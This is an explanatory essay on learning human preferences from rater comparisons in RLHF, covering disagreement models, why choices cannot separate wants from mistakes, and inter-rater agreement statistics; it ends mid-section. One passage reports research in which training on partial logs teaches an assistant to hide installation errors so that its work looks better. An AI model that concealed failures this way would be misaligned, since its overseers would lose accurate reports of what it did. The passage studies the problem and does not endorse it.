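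A high τ also doesn't show that people have different values. Saravanan and colleagues note that any stable difference between raters counts as persistent disagreement, including a difference in how they read the instructions. If half the raters consistently take "better" to mean "more concise", that raises τ even if all the raters would like to receive the same letter. The right response would be to rewrite the instructions, not to personalise the model. A bias that all raters share equally goes into μ, where it looks like an ordinary preference, and doesn't raise τ.

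The button has a similar limit. Someone may press it because the letters seem equally good or because they can't rank kindness against practical help, and a single button records both reasons as the same answer. Separate buttons would distinguish them if raters use them as intended.

For one pair of answers, Saravanan and colleagues' formulas guarantee the right response with 95 per cent probability after about 15,300 forced choices, 3,800 repeated questions and 240 answers with the button, assuming that τ and α are each at least 0.2 from the cut-offs that separate one response from another. These are worst-case guarantees, and the paper's simulations used far fewer answers, but no developer collects thousands of labels for each pair. A developer could more realistically repeat a sample of questions across a whole dataset and compute the average τ. This would measure how much of the disagreement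 is lasting, but not identify which pairs it affects.

### One score for a mixed population

Most developers pool everyone's labels and fit one score per answer, without separating raters into camps. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse what that score represents. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. This can include the rater's income, their mood or the instructions they were following.

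In the paper's main example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. So the chatbot learns to mention it less, which helps most users slightly but badly harms the few who need the money to attend college.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the score doesn't always follow the majority either. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often they beat the others on average. Suppose 60 per cent of users value answer P at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For answer Q, 90 per cent value it at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values answer R at 2. P has the highest average value, at 6, compared with 2.8 for Q and 2 for R, and 60 per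 cent of users prefer it to each rival. But Q wins 90 per cent of its comparisons with R and 40 per cent of those with P, an average of 65 per cent, while P averages 60 per cent. The fitted scores therefore put Q first.

There is no cycle in this example. Scores that put P above Q and Q above R would agree with the majority on every pair, but Bradley-Terry training doesn't produce them, because it fits the sizes of the majorities and no scores can match all of those sizes. The fitted model predicts that 46 per cent of users will choose P over Q, but 60 per cent do. The users who love P could get it to the top by falsely claiming to prefer R to Q, so a rater who understands the system has a reason to lie.

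Some hidden context is harmless. If raters differ only by random noise that is independent for each answer and has the same spread for every answer, the fitted scores still rank the answers by average value. The ranking can be wrong when some answers divide people much more than others do.

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for this in a public Anthropic dataset, in which some labels record which answer is more helpful and others which is less harmful. The type of request often reveals which criterion the rater used, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion to hide it. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 3.7 per cent of cases, compared with 25.1 per cent for one trained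 on both kinds of label. However, the model trained only on harmlessness labels was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers.

The researchers' remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. When they compared answers by the low end of that range, the best version ranked the harmful answer higher in only 13.4 per cent of cases, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell by just two points. A wide range is a useful warning, and in this experiment the researchers knew its cause because they had created it. But the model learns the range from anonymous forced choices, so elsewhere a wide range could come from raters who waver as well as from raters who firmly disagree.

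Even a developer who knew μ, τ and α exactly could not always tell which of two letters has the higher average value. Suppose letter A is worth 0 to everyone, while letter B is worth 3 to half the readers and −1 to the other half. On average B is better by 1. Now suppose B is worth 1 to half the readers and −3 to the other half. On average B is now worse by 1. In both cases the choices split evenly, both camps have settled preferences and nobody presses the button. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this pair of cases to prove that no method can always recover the order of average value from comparisons, because each comparison records which letter a person prefers but not how much it matters to them.

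## Why choices alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

A rater who prefers one answer may still choose the other. If this happens at random, it averages out over many labels. But a mistake that a rater keeps making in the same direction looks the same in the dataset as a preference, however many labels the developer collects.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits behaviour into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each possible action a number for how much the person wants it. The planner turns those wants into actions, and it includes the person's skills, habits, false beliefs and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

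### Three raters with the same labels

Suppose a rater, Priya, compares pairs of answers that differ mainly in length and picks the longer one 80 per cent of the time. She may want longer answers. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the longer answer would then score about 1.39 points higher, because 1/(1 + exp(-1.39)) is about 0.80, and the other 20 per cent of her choices would be noise.

She may instead be busy and want whichever answer is quicker to read, which she judges by the layout. Longer answers tend to have headings and bullet points, which make them look quick to read. In this case, the longer answer is worth less to her, but her planner leads her to choose it 80 per cent of the time.

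Or she may not care about length at all, and simply have a habit of clicking whichever answer fills more of the screen.

A model trained on these labels will give long answers. Those answers suit Priya if she wants length, waste her time if she wants brevity, and make no difference to her if she chose them out of habit.

The developer could remove the headings and bullet points and see whether Priya starts picking short answers. If she does, the layout explanation looks right, but she may simply like headings and have been getting what she wanted. Asking her would also be sensible, but her reply is another piece of behaviour, and people can be wrong about why they chose something.

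### Any want fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line. Choose the planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward function is. They even let the observer know what the person would do in every possible situation, so a shortage of data isn't the problem. (Their people always act the same way in a given situation, but the set-up can imitate random choices like Priya's.)

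They see this as a case of David Hume's point that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

An obvious response is that a planner that ignores what the person wants is a silly explanation, and that we should prefer simpler and more natural ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that simplicity doesn't help. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the explanation, and describe three "degenerate" explanations that are always nearly as short as any other:

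- Priya wants nothing. Her planner is a fixed rule for what to click, and it happens to produce her labels.
- Priya wants exactly what she does. Every choice she makes has a reward of 1 and every alternative 0, and she always takes the higher reward. On this account she wanted the shorter answer in precisely the 20 per cent of cases where she picked it.
- Priya wants the opposite of everything she does. Every choice she makes has a reward of −1 and every alternative 0, and she always takes the lower reward.

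The three degenerate explanations are short because each needs only a program for Priya's behaviour and another line or two. That program need not be much longer than the simplest explanation of her behaviour, since any explanation that fits her becomes such a program once we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. If the simplest explanation takes 10,000 characters and the added instruction and lines take 100, each degenerate explanation fits within 10,100.

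The same method works on a sensible explanation. Suppose Priya wants clear answers and usually manages to pick them. If we negate both her reward function and her planner, the signs cancel. In the new explanation, she wants unclear answers and usually fails to pick them. It fits the same behaviour and is only two minus signs longer.

### How much of the argument is proved

The result that any reward function fits any behaviour is fully proved. The results about simplicity are also proved, but only for a "reasonable" programming language, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as one where the extra instructions are short. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, and computer scientists have no agreed definition that would exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that switching to a measure that counts a program's running time doesn't solve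 the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that a sensible explanation is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. A full account of someone's biases would have to include, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes what they will pay, and why the effect seems larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

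This conjecture is easier to doubt. The shortest program for Priya's behaviour may contain her goals and her typical mistakes, since that could be how her mind works. The sensible explanation would then be about as short as the others, including the version with two minus signs, so simplicity still couldn't pick out the right one. That conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the conjecture.

An observer might be able to tell what someone wants by examining the calculations behind their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. If she wants money, she has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she has judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. Alice calls in both cases, but an observer who could read her calculations would know which of these opposite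 wants she had. If Alice is human, though, the observer would first have to work out which activity in her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob's confidence.

### How costly a wrong guess can be

Regret is how much worse a policy turns out than the best available one, judged by what the person really wants. Suppose a long answer is worth 1 to Priya, a medium one 0 and a short one −1 if she wants length, and the reverse if she wants brevity. A developer who always supplies long answers risks a regret of 2, the largest possible. Medium answers have a regret of 1 either way. No policy can guarantee less than 1, because any change that lowers regret in one case raises it by the same amount in the other.

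This is a small case of a general result that Armstrong and Mindermann take from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy an AI system follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst possible. Nobody can rule out that reward function, though it may be unlikely. If most people who pick long answers want long answers, the expected loss from supplying them is much smaller, but people's choices alone can't establish that they do.

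Armstrong and Mindermann use the term normative assumptions for claims about what people want, or how well they pursue it, that no observation can establish. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would settle the rest.

### Assuming that raters are roughly rational

Developers nearly always assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. People choose better options more often than worse ones, and mistakes become rarer as the difference grows:

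P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-β(r(A) - r(B))))

The number β (beta) represents how reliably the rater picks the better answer, and setting it to 1 gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Priya's labels determine only the product of β and the difference in scores, which is 1.39. The longer answer is 1.39 points better for her if β is 1, 0.69 points better if β is 2, and 1.39 points worse if β is −1. Developers exclude the last case by assuming that β is positive. They also exclude the rater with a habit, because the formula predicts an even split when two answers are equally good.

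A positive β is very plausible for most raters and most answers. But β has to be positive for the particular feature in question, and a rater who is sensible about nearly everything can still be wrong about which answers are quick to read.

Some newer models allow the noise to differ between answers, which creates another ambiguity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer an average score and a spread, and proves that multiplying every average and spread by the same positive number leaves the predicted choices unchanged. To remove this ambiguity, it adds information from outside the comparisons, in the form of two fixed thresholds for individual answers. Noise may also vary over time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that a rater's state changes during the work and distorts the labels, as might happen if the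 rater gets tired.

Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that in the worst case, a tiny bias in behaviour that a model of raters misses can lead to an arbitrarily large error about what someone wants. Under further assumptions that they consider reasonable, the error grows only in proportion to the error in the model. In that case, a more accurate psychological model of raters would be useful even if it never became perfect.

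Biases can even be informative to an observer who knows about them. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whatever the rewards beyond it, while an optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward. Only the optimist's route reveals which reward is larger. The paper also finds that an observer who wrongly treats biased people as noisily rational infers what they want much less accurately than one who models their biases correctly.

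Weaker assumptions about rationality may not be enough to infer what people want from their choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning what works for them. It gives general guarantees for inferring their preferences if they are noisily rational, but not if they only learn to do nearly as well as possible. Someone who has settled on the best option may never reveal how they would rank the rest.

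### Learning mistakes from tasks with known goals

Another approach is to study people's mistakes where their goal is already known, then correct for those mistakes elsewhere. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using simulated agents that moved around small grids with rewards on some squares. Some agents were short-sighted, for instance, or overconfident about where their next step would take them. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the agents' planning on 7,000 grids where it was given the rewards, then used it to infer the rewards on another 1,000 grids.

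They scored each method by how much reward someone would collect by acting on its conclusions. Learning from known goals yielded an average of 89.5 per cent of the maximum reward across 12 types of agent. Assuming noisy rationality yielded 79.7 per cent, and assuming perfect rationality yielded 67.0 per cent. A method that was given no goals, but started by assuming that agents were nearly rational and adjusted from there, yielded 86.4 per cent.

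Without that starting assumption, the same method earned 2.6 per cent, yet it predicted the agents' moves better than any other method. For perfectly rational agents on new grids, it predicted 72 per cent of moves correctly, compared with 62 per cent for the method that was given some of the goals. This is strong evidence that a model can predict what people do very well and still be almost useless for working out what they want. Matching held-out preference labels therefore shows only that a reward model can predict those labels.

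The learned planners were imperfect copies, which reduced performance considerably. For perfectly rational agents, an exact model of their planning scored 98.1 per cent, compared with 86.9 per cent for a model learned from known goals. The researchers knew the true rewards because all the agents were simulated.

A developer could try something similar with Priya, using pairs of programs with a bug planted in one. If she often picks the longer program when it's the broken one, her liking for length is a mistake in that task. To apply this to condolence letters, the developer has to assume that she wanted the working program and that she makes the same mistake with letters. The first assumption is hard to dispute, but the second is much less safe, because length could mislead her about code and still be something she values in a letter. Shah and colleagues themselves call it a strong assumption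 that people plan the same way across tasks.

### Changing what people experience

An observer can also intervene. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses between options, sees whether each choice succeeds, and gradually favours the options that seem to work. The observer sees only the choices.

Suppose the user has a tool that works half the time, but the user overlooks 10 per cent of its successes and mistakes 30 per cent of its failures for successes. The tool then seems to work 60 per cent of the time, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Biechy and colleagues prove that this user behaves exactly like an unbiased one whose tool works 60 per cent of the time. No test based on their choices can tell the two users apart better than guessing, however long the observer watches.

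Confirmation bias is different, because a user who has it dismisses more failures the more confident they already are. If the observer makes a confident user's favourite tool fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will give up on it and a biased one will keep using it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of failures lets the observer tell the two apart as reliably as they like. The test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on confidence, and nobody yet knows whether an observer could detect confirmation bias by watching without intervening.

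In the proof, the observer has to distinguish only between an unbiased user and a biased one, both of whom want the tool to work. Someone who enjoys using the tool whether or not it works would also keep using it. The intervention therefore identifies the bias only if the observer has already assumed what the user wants. It also requires deliberately making things go wrong for people.

### Using the judgements people share

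People constantly judge one another to be mistaken, and they often agree about who is mistaken. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions, since their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. A developer could try to use the same assumptions.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to estimate how likely each label is to reflect a known cognitive bias. Labels that seem biased get a lower β, so they count for less in training. They tested this on questions that tend to trigger such biases, with simulated raters who favoured the biased answer three to one. Before training, the model gave the correct answer 42.4 per cent of the time. Ordinary training on these labels reduced that to less than 2 per cent, while training with the suspicious labels weighted down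 raised it to 67.6 per cent.

The gains depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases it recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, but by one point at most for the four it recognised less than 55 per cent of the time. For some biases, the judge systematically picked the wrong answer as the biased one. To know when to reverse its verdicts, the researchers too needed information from outside the labels, which they got from 20 examples of each bias with known answers.

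Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in overriding what people say they prefer, but defend doing so where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. The questions in those experiments have answers that nearly everyone accepts on reflection. In one famous example, people read about a politically active woman called Linda and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. No comparable rule determines how long a condolence letter should be.

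People also do not always share judgements about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle involving gambles. The participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Philosophers of language met a similar problem earlier. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes W. V. O. Quine's translator, who must work out an unknown language using only its speakers' behaviour and surroundings. Quine argued that no translation would be uniquely correct. His student Donald Davidson noted that what speakers hold true depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, so an interpreter can't work out either without the other. His solution was a principle of charity, which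 the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides into two parts. The interpreter assumes, roughly, that speakers are mostly consistent (coherence) and mostly right about the world around them (correspondence).

This is close to Priya's case, with wants in place of meanings. Davidson thought interpreters must assume, rather than discover, that people are mostly rational in order to interpret anyone at all. That fits Armstrong and Mindermann's view that such assumptions don't come from data. The principle of charity rules out a Priya who fails at everything she attempts, but it allows both a Priya who likes long answers and a generally sensible Priya who misjudges reading time.

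A stronger version of charity might do more to separate wants from mistakes. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that people value many things only as means to something else. For example, they value a flu vaccination because they don't want flu. If Priya reads answers between meetings and hates running late, that suggests she would prefer short ones. This is reasonable evidence, but it depends on her wants fitting together sensibly, which is again an assumption about how rational she is.

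### When raters see only part of the work

Raters can also choose badly because they haven't seen everything. The woman with the bakery plan read all of one review and only the start of the other, so she was comparing the first review with her guess about the rest of the second.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who judge an AI system by an incomplete record of what it did. The paper assumes noisy rationality, except that raters respond to the value they *expect* given what they saw. In one example, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages, and raters see only a log. If the log doesn't mention a program, the assistant may never have tried to install it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error. When raters aren't suspicious enough, training teaches the assistant to hide errors, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive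 inflation.

In another example, a successful installation produces no message unless the assistant turns on a long, detailed log that raters would rather not read. If raters assume that no message means the assistant did nothing, it learns to produce the log anyway. This is overjustification, where a system does something worse for people so that they don't underestimate it. Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same events always produce the same record, training that favours what looks best over what is best must lead to at least one of these two faults.

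Knowing what raters believe doesn't always let a developer correct for it. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not error messages were switched off. Suppose raters think the two equally likely, and their choices show that a successful log is worth 4 to them on average. The labels would be the same if both kinds of success were worth 4, or if an honest one were worth 0 and one with errors switched off were worth 8. A developer who assumed the second would train the assistant to hide errors, even with a perfect model of what raters believe.

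In the example with the long log, by contrast, the raters' choices and beliefs are enough to identify what they want, except for a constant added to every score. Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four simple cases with simulated raters. It led to the best behaviour in three, although they attributed one of those results to luck.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop the idea in terms of features, the general properties people care about. In an early experiment, raters watching a video approved of a robot hand that seemed to be holding a ball but was only in front of it. A developer who knew that the raters believed the hand was holding the ball could treat their approval as approval of holding it. Lang and Forré prove that this kind of correction can recover what people want if the raters' beliefs about what they are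 shown vary enough to cover every combination of features that could occur. The proof assumes that the developer already knows everything about how raters arrive at their feedback except what they want.

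## What agreement between raters shows

Developers rarely know what raters believe about an answer or what mistakes they tend to make, so most give the same pair of answers to several raters and count how often they choose the same one. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that labeling teams often treat this agreement as their main sign of quality, partly because it is easy to calculate and needs no answer key.

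### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It can be very high even when the raters share only a tendency to say yes. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) had two people check 400 invented situations for *PairPref*, a test of whether AI assistants know when to apply a remembered preference. One question was whether the user's request was natural and answerable. The first rater accepted 397 requests and the second accepted 394. They agreed on 391, or 97.75 per cent.

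But the first rater's three rejects and the second rater's six had no request in common. People who accept nearly everything will nearly always agree, even if they choose what to reject by rolling dice. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement - expected agreement)/(1 - expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each accepted requests at their usual rate but chose which ones at random. Both would accept a request with probability 0.9925 × 0.985, and both would reject it with probability 0.0075 × 0.015. These probabilities add up to 0.97773, slightly more than the observed agreement of 0.9775, so kappa is about -0.010.

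The same two people also judged whether the remembered preference applied in each situation. They agreed 99.25 per cent of the time, barely more than 97.75 per cent. Kappa was 0.985 because the answers were split about evenly between yes and no, so the agreement expected by chance was only about 50 per cent.

The raters rejected so few requests that a single item makes a large difference to kappa. If just one request had appeared on both lists of rejects, kappa would have been 0.21 instead of near zero. The low kappa therefore doesn't show that the raters were careless, and these labels are best treated as no evidence about whether they can spot a bad request.

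Most preference labels don't have this problem. If the interface shuffles the two answers and forces a choice, the agreement expected by chance is 50 per cent, and kappa is twice the raw agreement, minus one. Two raters who agree 73 per cent of the time therefore have a kappa of 0.46.

For scores on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, in which large disagreements count for more than small ones. Another option is Krippendorff's alpha, which also copes with more than two raters and with missing scores:

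alpha = 1 - (observed disagreement/expected disagreement)

With scores from 1 to 5, disagreement is usually measured as the average squared difference between two scores. If this average is 1 for two scores of the same summary and 2 for two scores drawn at random from the whole dataset, alpha is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

### How often raters agree

OpenAI's summarisation project began collecting comparisons before most others and published detailed agreement rates. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), covers answers to general requests. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) covers open-ended conversation. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared chatbots' answers to 80 questions. *HREF*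 (2024) and *RMB* (2024) used human labels to test automatic evaluators and reward models.

| Task | Source | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Two raters | 72% |
| | | Two researchers | 73% |
| | | A rater and a researcher | 77% |
| General requests, 2022 | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Two raters who supplied training data | 72.6% |
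| | | Two raters who did not | 77.3% |
| Conversation, 2022 | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | A rater and a researcher | about 63% |
| Chatbot answers, 2023 | *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | Two raters, leaving out ties | 81% |
| Eleven kinds of instruction, 2024 | *HREF* | One rater and the others | 67.0% on average |
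| Helpfulness, 2024 | *RMB* | Raters with one another | 70% |
| Harmlessness, 2024 | *RMB* | Raters with one another | 86% |

These figures are hard to compare. The 81 per cent for chatbot answers drops to 63 when ties count as a third verdict, although chance agreement also drops, from 50 per cent to 33. The choice of pairs affects agreement as much as the choice of raters. Stiennon and colleagues found that their least proficient raters agreed with researchers about 65 per cent of the time on the hardest comparisons, while their most proficient agreed about 85 per cent of the time on the easiest. A developer could therefore raise agreement just by picking pairs in which one answer is obviously worse.

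The chatbot study also found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85 per cent of the time, more often than they agreed with one another. A model can do this without being a better judge than people, simply by picking the popular answer. If 90 per cent of raters favour one answer, a model that always picks it agrees with 90 per cent of them, while two raters picked at random agree 82 per cent of the time. When raters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgment, and in 34 per cent of cases the raters were willing to change their choice. Agreement measured after such changes would be higher partly because the raters had followed GPT-4.

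Developers can also raise agreement by throwing labels away. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) describes how Nvidia collected helpfulness scores for about 21,000 answers. Weighted kappa was 0.465 at first. Nvidia and its vendor then clarified the guidelines, kept only the three closest of up to five scores for each answer, and removed raters who consistently disagreed with others. Kappa rose to 0.706. Dropping the pairs on which scores still differed most brought it to 0.791. By then, Nvidia and the vendor had excluded about half of all scores.

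Clearer guidelines may well have improved the labels, but keeping only the three closest of five ratings would have raised kappa even if nobody's judgement had improved. When five people each toss a coin, at least three of the coins always match, so keeping the three closest results would give perfect agreement even though the tosses are random. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 24 per cent of about 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, even after setting aside cases with only ties or slight preferences.

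Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that Nvidia's later collection had a weighted kappa of 0.890 after similar filtering, with 0.897 for programming tasks and 0.857 for tasks in languages other than English. They attribute this agreement partly to the filtering and stricter recruitment. It is less clear whether such filtering produces better reward models, since Stiennon and colleagues found that their attempts to filter labels generally made reward models less accurate, and that leaving out the raters with poorer agreement didn't help.

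### What low and high reliability imply

Unreliable scores can't correlate strongly with anything. We can treat each average score as a stable part, which another panel of similar raters would reproduce, plus noise. The noise is unrelated to anything else, so it can only weaken a correlation. If R is the share of the variance in scores that is stable, their correlation with any other quantity can't exceed the square root of R.

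*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives this ceiling from a hypothetical perfect predictor, which always gives the average score that such raters would give an item. Even this predictor can't match the actual scores exactly, because those scores contain noise. In one application, an AI model predicted how people would rate the quality of recorded speech. On recordings with bursts of distortion, its predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with the ratings. The ceiling was 0.70, so noise in the ratings explains part of the low correlation, but the model also had room to improve.

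Averaging more raters raises the ceiling. If one rater's scores have reliability R₁, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

Rₖ = k × R₁/(1 + (k - 1) × R₁)

SummEval is a public dataset of scored news summaries. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) estimated that a single crowdworker's coherence scores in this dataset had a reliability of 0.493. This means that about 49.3 per cent of the variation was common to the crowdworkers and 50.7 per cent was individual. Averaging the scores of five crowdworkers keeps the common part at 49.3 but divides the individual part by five, to about 10.1. The reliability of the average is therefore 49.3 out of 59.4, or 0.829. The ceiling on the scores' correlation with any other measure is the square root of their reliability, so it rises from 0.70 to 0.91.

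Both results assume that raters' individual errors are unrelated. An error that every rater makes belongs to the common part, so it has the same effect in the formula as a correct judgement. If all five crowdworkers overrate long summaries, their average ratings of those summaries will reliably be too high, and so will the ratings from Cumlin's perfect predictor.

The rate at which two raters agree only loosely limits how often they are wrong. Suppose that one answer in every pair really is better, and that two raters agree on 73 per cent of pairs. On the other 27 per cent, exactly one of them is wrong, which makes 13.5 per cent of all labels errors. Where they agree, they could be right every time or wrong every time, so the total share of errors could be anywhere from 13.5 to 86.5 per cent. Nobody thinks that it is usually near the top of that range, but ruling that out requires a further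 assumption, such as that each rater is right more often than not. Some statistical models use assumptions of this kind to estimate accuracy from agreement.

### Two reliable panels that disagree

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) tested automatic measures of summary quality in *SummEval*. They used 1,600 summaries, one from each of 16 AI systems for each of 100 news articles. Five crowdworkers and three experts followed the same instructions to score every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The crowdworkers had long records of approved work, lived in English-speaking countries and earned an average of 12 dollars an hour. Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarisation, and the third had written a thesis on it.

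Each panel's average scores were reliable. Narayanan estimated their reliability at 0.82 to 0.83 for the crowdworkers and 0.71 to 0.96 for the experts, depending on the quality they were scoring. If noise were the only source of difference between the panels, their average coherence scores would have correlated at 0.81, the square root of 0.829 × 0.792. The actual correlations were 0.040 for coherence, 0.006 for consistency, 0.052 for fluency and 0.072 for relevance, so one panel's score for a summary barely helps predict the other's. Fabbri and colleagues reported a correlation close to zero in 2020 and went on to use only the experts' scores.

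Narayanan then used Qwen2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, as AI judges to score the same summaries. The largest model's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' scores and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. As model size increased, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never rose much above 0.05. A developer would therefore think the largest model a fairly good judge or discard it, depending on whether they checked it against the experts or the crowdworkers.

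Each crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four workers' scores, so they weren't scoring at random. Narayanan found that the system that wrote a summary explained 18 to 34 per cent of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1 per cent in the crowdworkers', no more than expected by chance. The article being summarised explained 11 to 16 per cent of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance. The crowdworkers may therefore have been responding partly to the news story rather than the summary, but this leaves most of their agreement unexplained.

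Fabbri and colleagues suggested that the crowdworkers let an overall impression influence all four scores. Narayanan found that this could explain very little of the gap, because the two panels' overall scores barely correlated either. Summary length didn't explain the gap.

A clerical mistake could produce the same pattern, though this is speculation. If someone had attached the crowdworkers' scores to the wrong summaries of the right article, the five scores for each entry would still resemble one another, and scores would still differ between articles but no longer between systems. Narayanan's copy of the data reproduces the published alpha, but it would do so even after such a mix-up, because alpha doesn't depend on which summary a set of scores belongs to. Narayanan doesn't identify a cause but suspects differences in how the researchers commissioned the two panels. Either cause would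 leave agreement within each panel just as high.

The case also doesn't show which panel is right. The experts have an advantage if the aim is to compare systems, since their scores differ between systems and the crowdworkers' do not. But a measure can separate systems and still be a bad measure of quality, as summary length shows by separating them about as well as the experts' scores do. The AI judge's agreement with the experts isn't decisive either, because the judge may have learned the same conventions for good summaries. Narayanan also warns against concluding that crowdworkers do poor work.

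The experts' agreement came partly from a second round. When they scored alone, their alpha was 0.41, lower than the crowdworkers' 0.49. Fabbri and colleagues considered both figures unacceptably low, though alpha here describes individual scores, and an average of several scores can be reliable even when alpha is low. They then showed the experts their colleagues' scores and had them recheck any that differed by more than two points, which raised alpha to 0.71.

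This rise may come partly from experts correcting oversights, such as a factual error that only one of them had noticed, and partly from experts moving towards the group. Fabbri and colleagues recognised the risk of conformity and encouraged the experts to remain critical, but alpha goes up in both cases. The experts' final scores were no longer independent, so their high reliability partly reflects the second round. OpenAI's researchers saw a similar effect when they compared summaries. They agreed with one another 65 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on difficulty, but about 95 per cent of the time in cases they had discussed.

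### Errors that raters share

Nobody knows which panel was mistaken in the SummEval case, but some shared errors are easy to check. Anthropic told its crowdworkers in 2022 that lying isn't helpful, yet *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that they often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. Anyone could have discovered this by clicking the links. Adding another rater who doesn't click makes the agreement look more impressive but gives no information about whether the links work.

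Anthropic didn't select raters for their agreement. It hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Crowds often judge well when people's errors point in different directions and cancel out. But when raters miss dead links, their errors all favour the answer that seems better sourced, so they don't cancel out.

In another example, from OpenAI's earlier summarisation project, the raters thought much more highly of the summaries than the researchers did. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), three raters compared each of the model's summaries with one written by a person. The majority preferred the model's summary for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the text. Raters also preferred the first three sentences of a post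 to the human summary 97 per cent of the time.

The researchers concluded that the raters had judged a different quality from the one they wanted the model to learn. They suspected that some raters mainly checked whether sentences were copied, because this is quick. But the raters' written instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, and didn't mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of Reddit posts from each model, 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. Many of the labels may therefore have been correct under the instructions, even though they were wrong by the standard the researchers had in mind. A larger majority of raters would not have revealed this difference.

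Harvey and colleagues describe more general ways this can happen. Raters may all misunderstand the concept, share a mistaken assumption, or read an ambiguous instruction the same way.

### When agreement is good evidence

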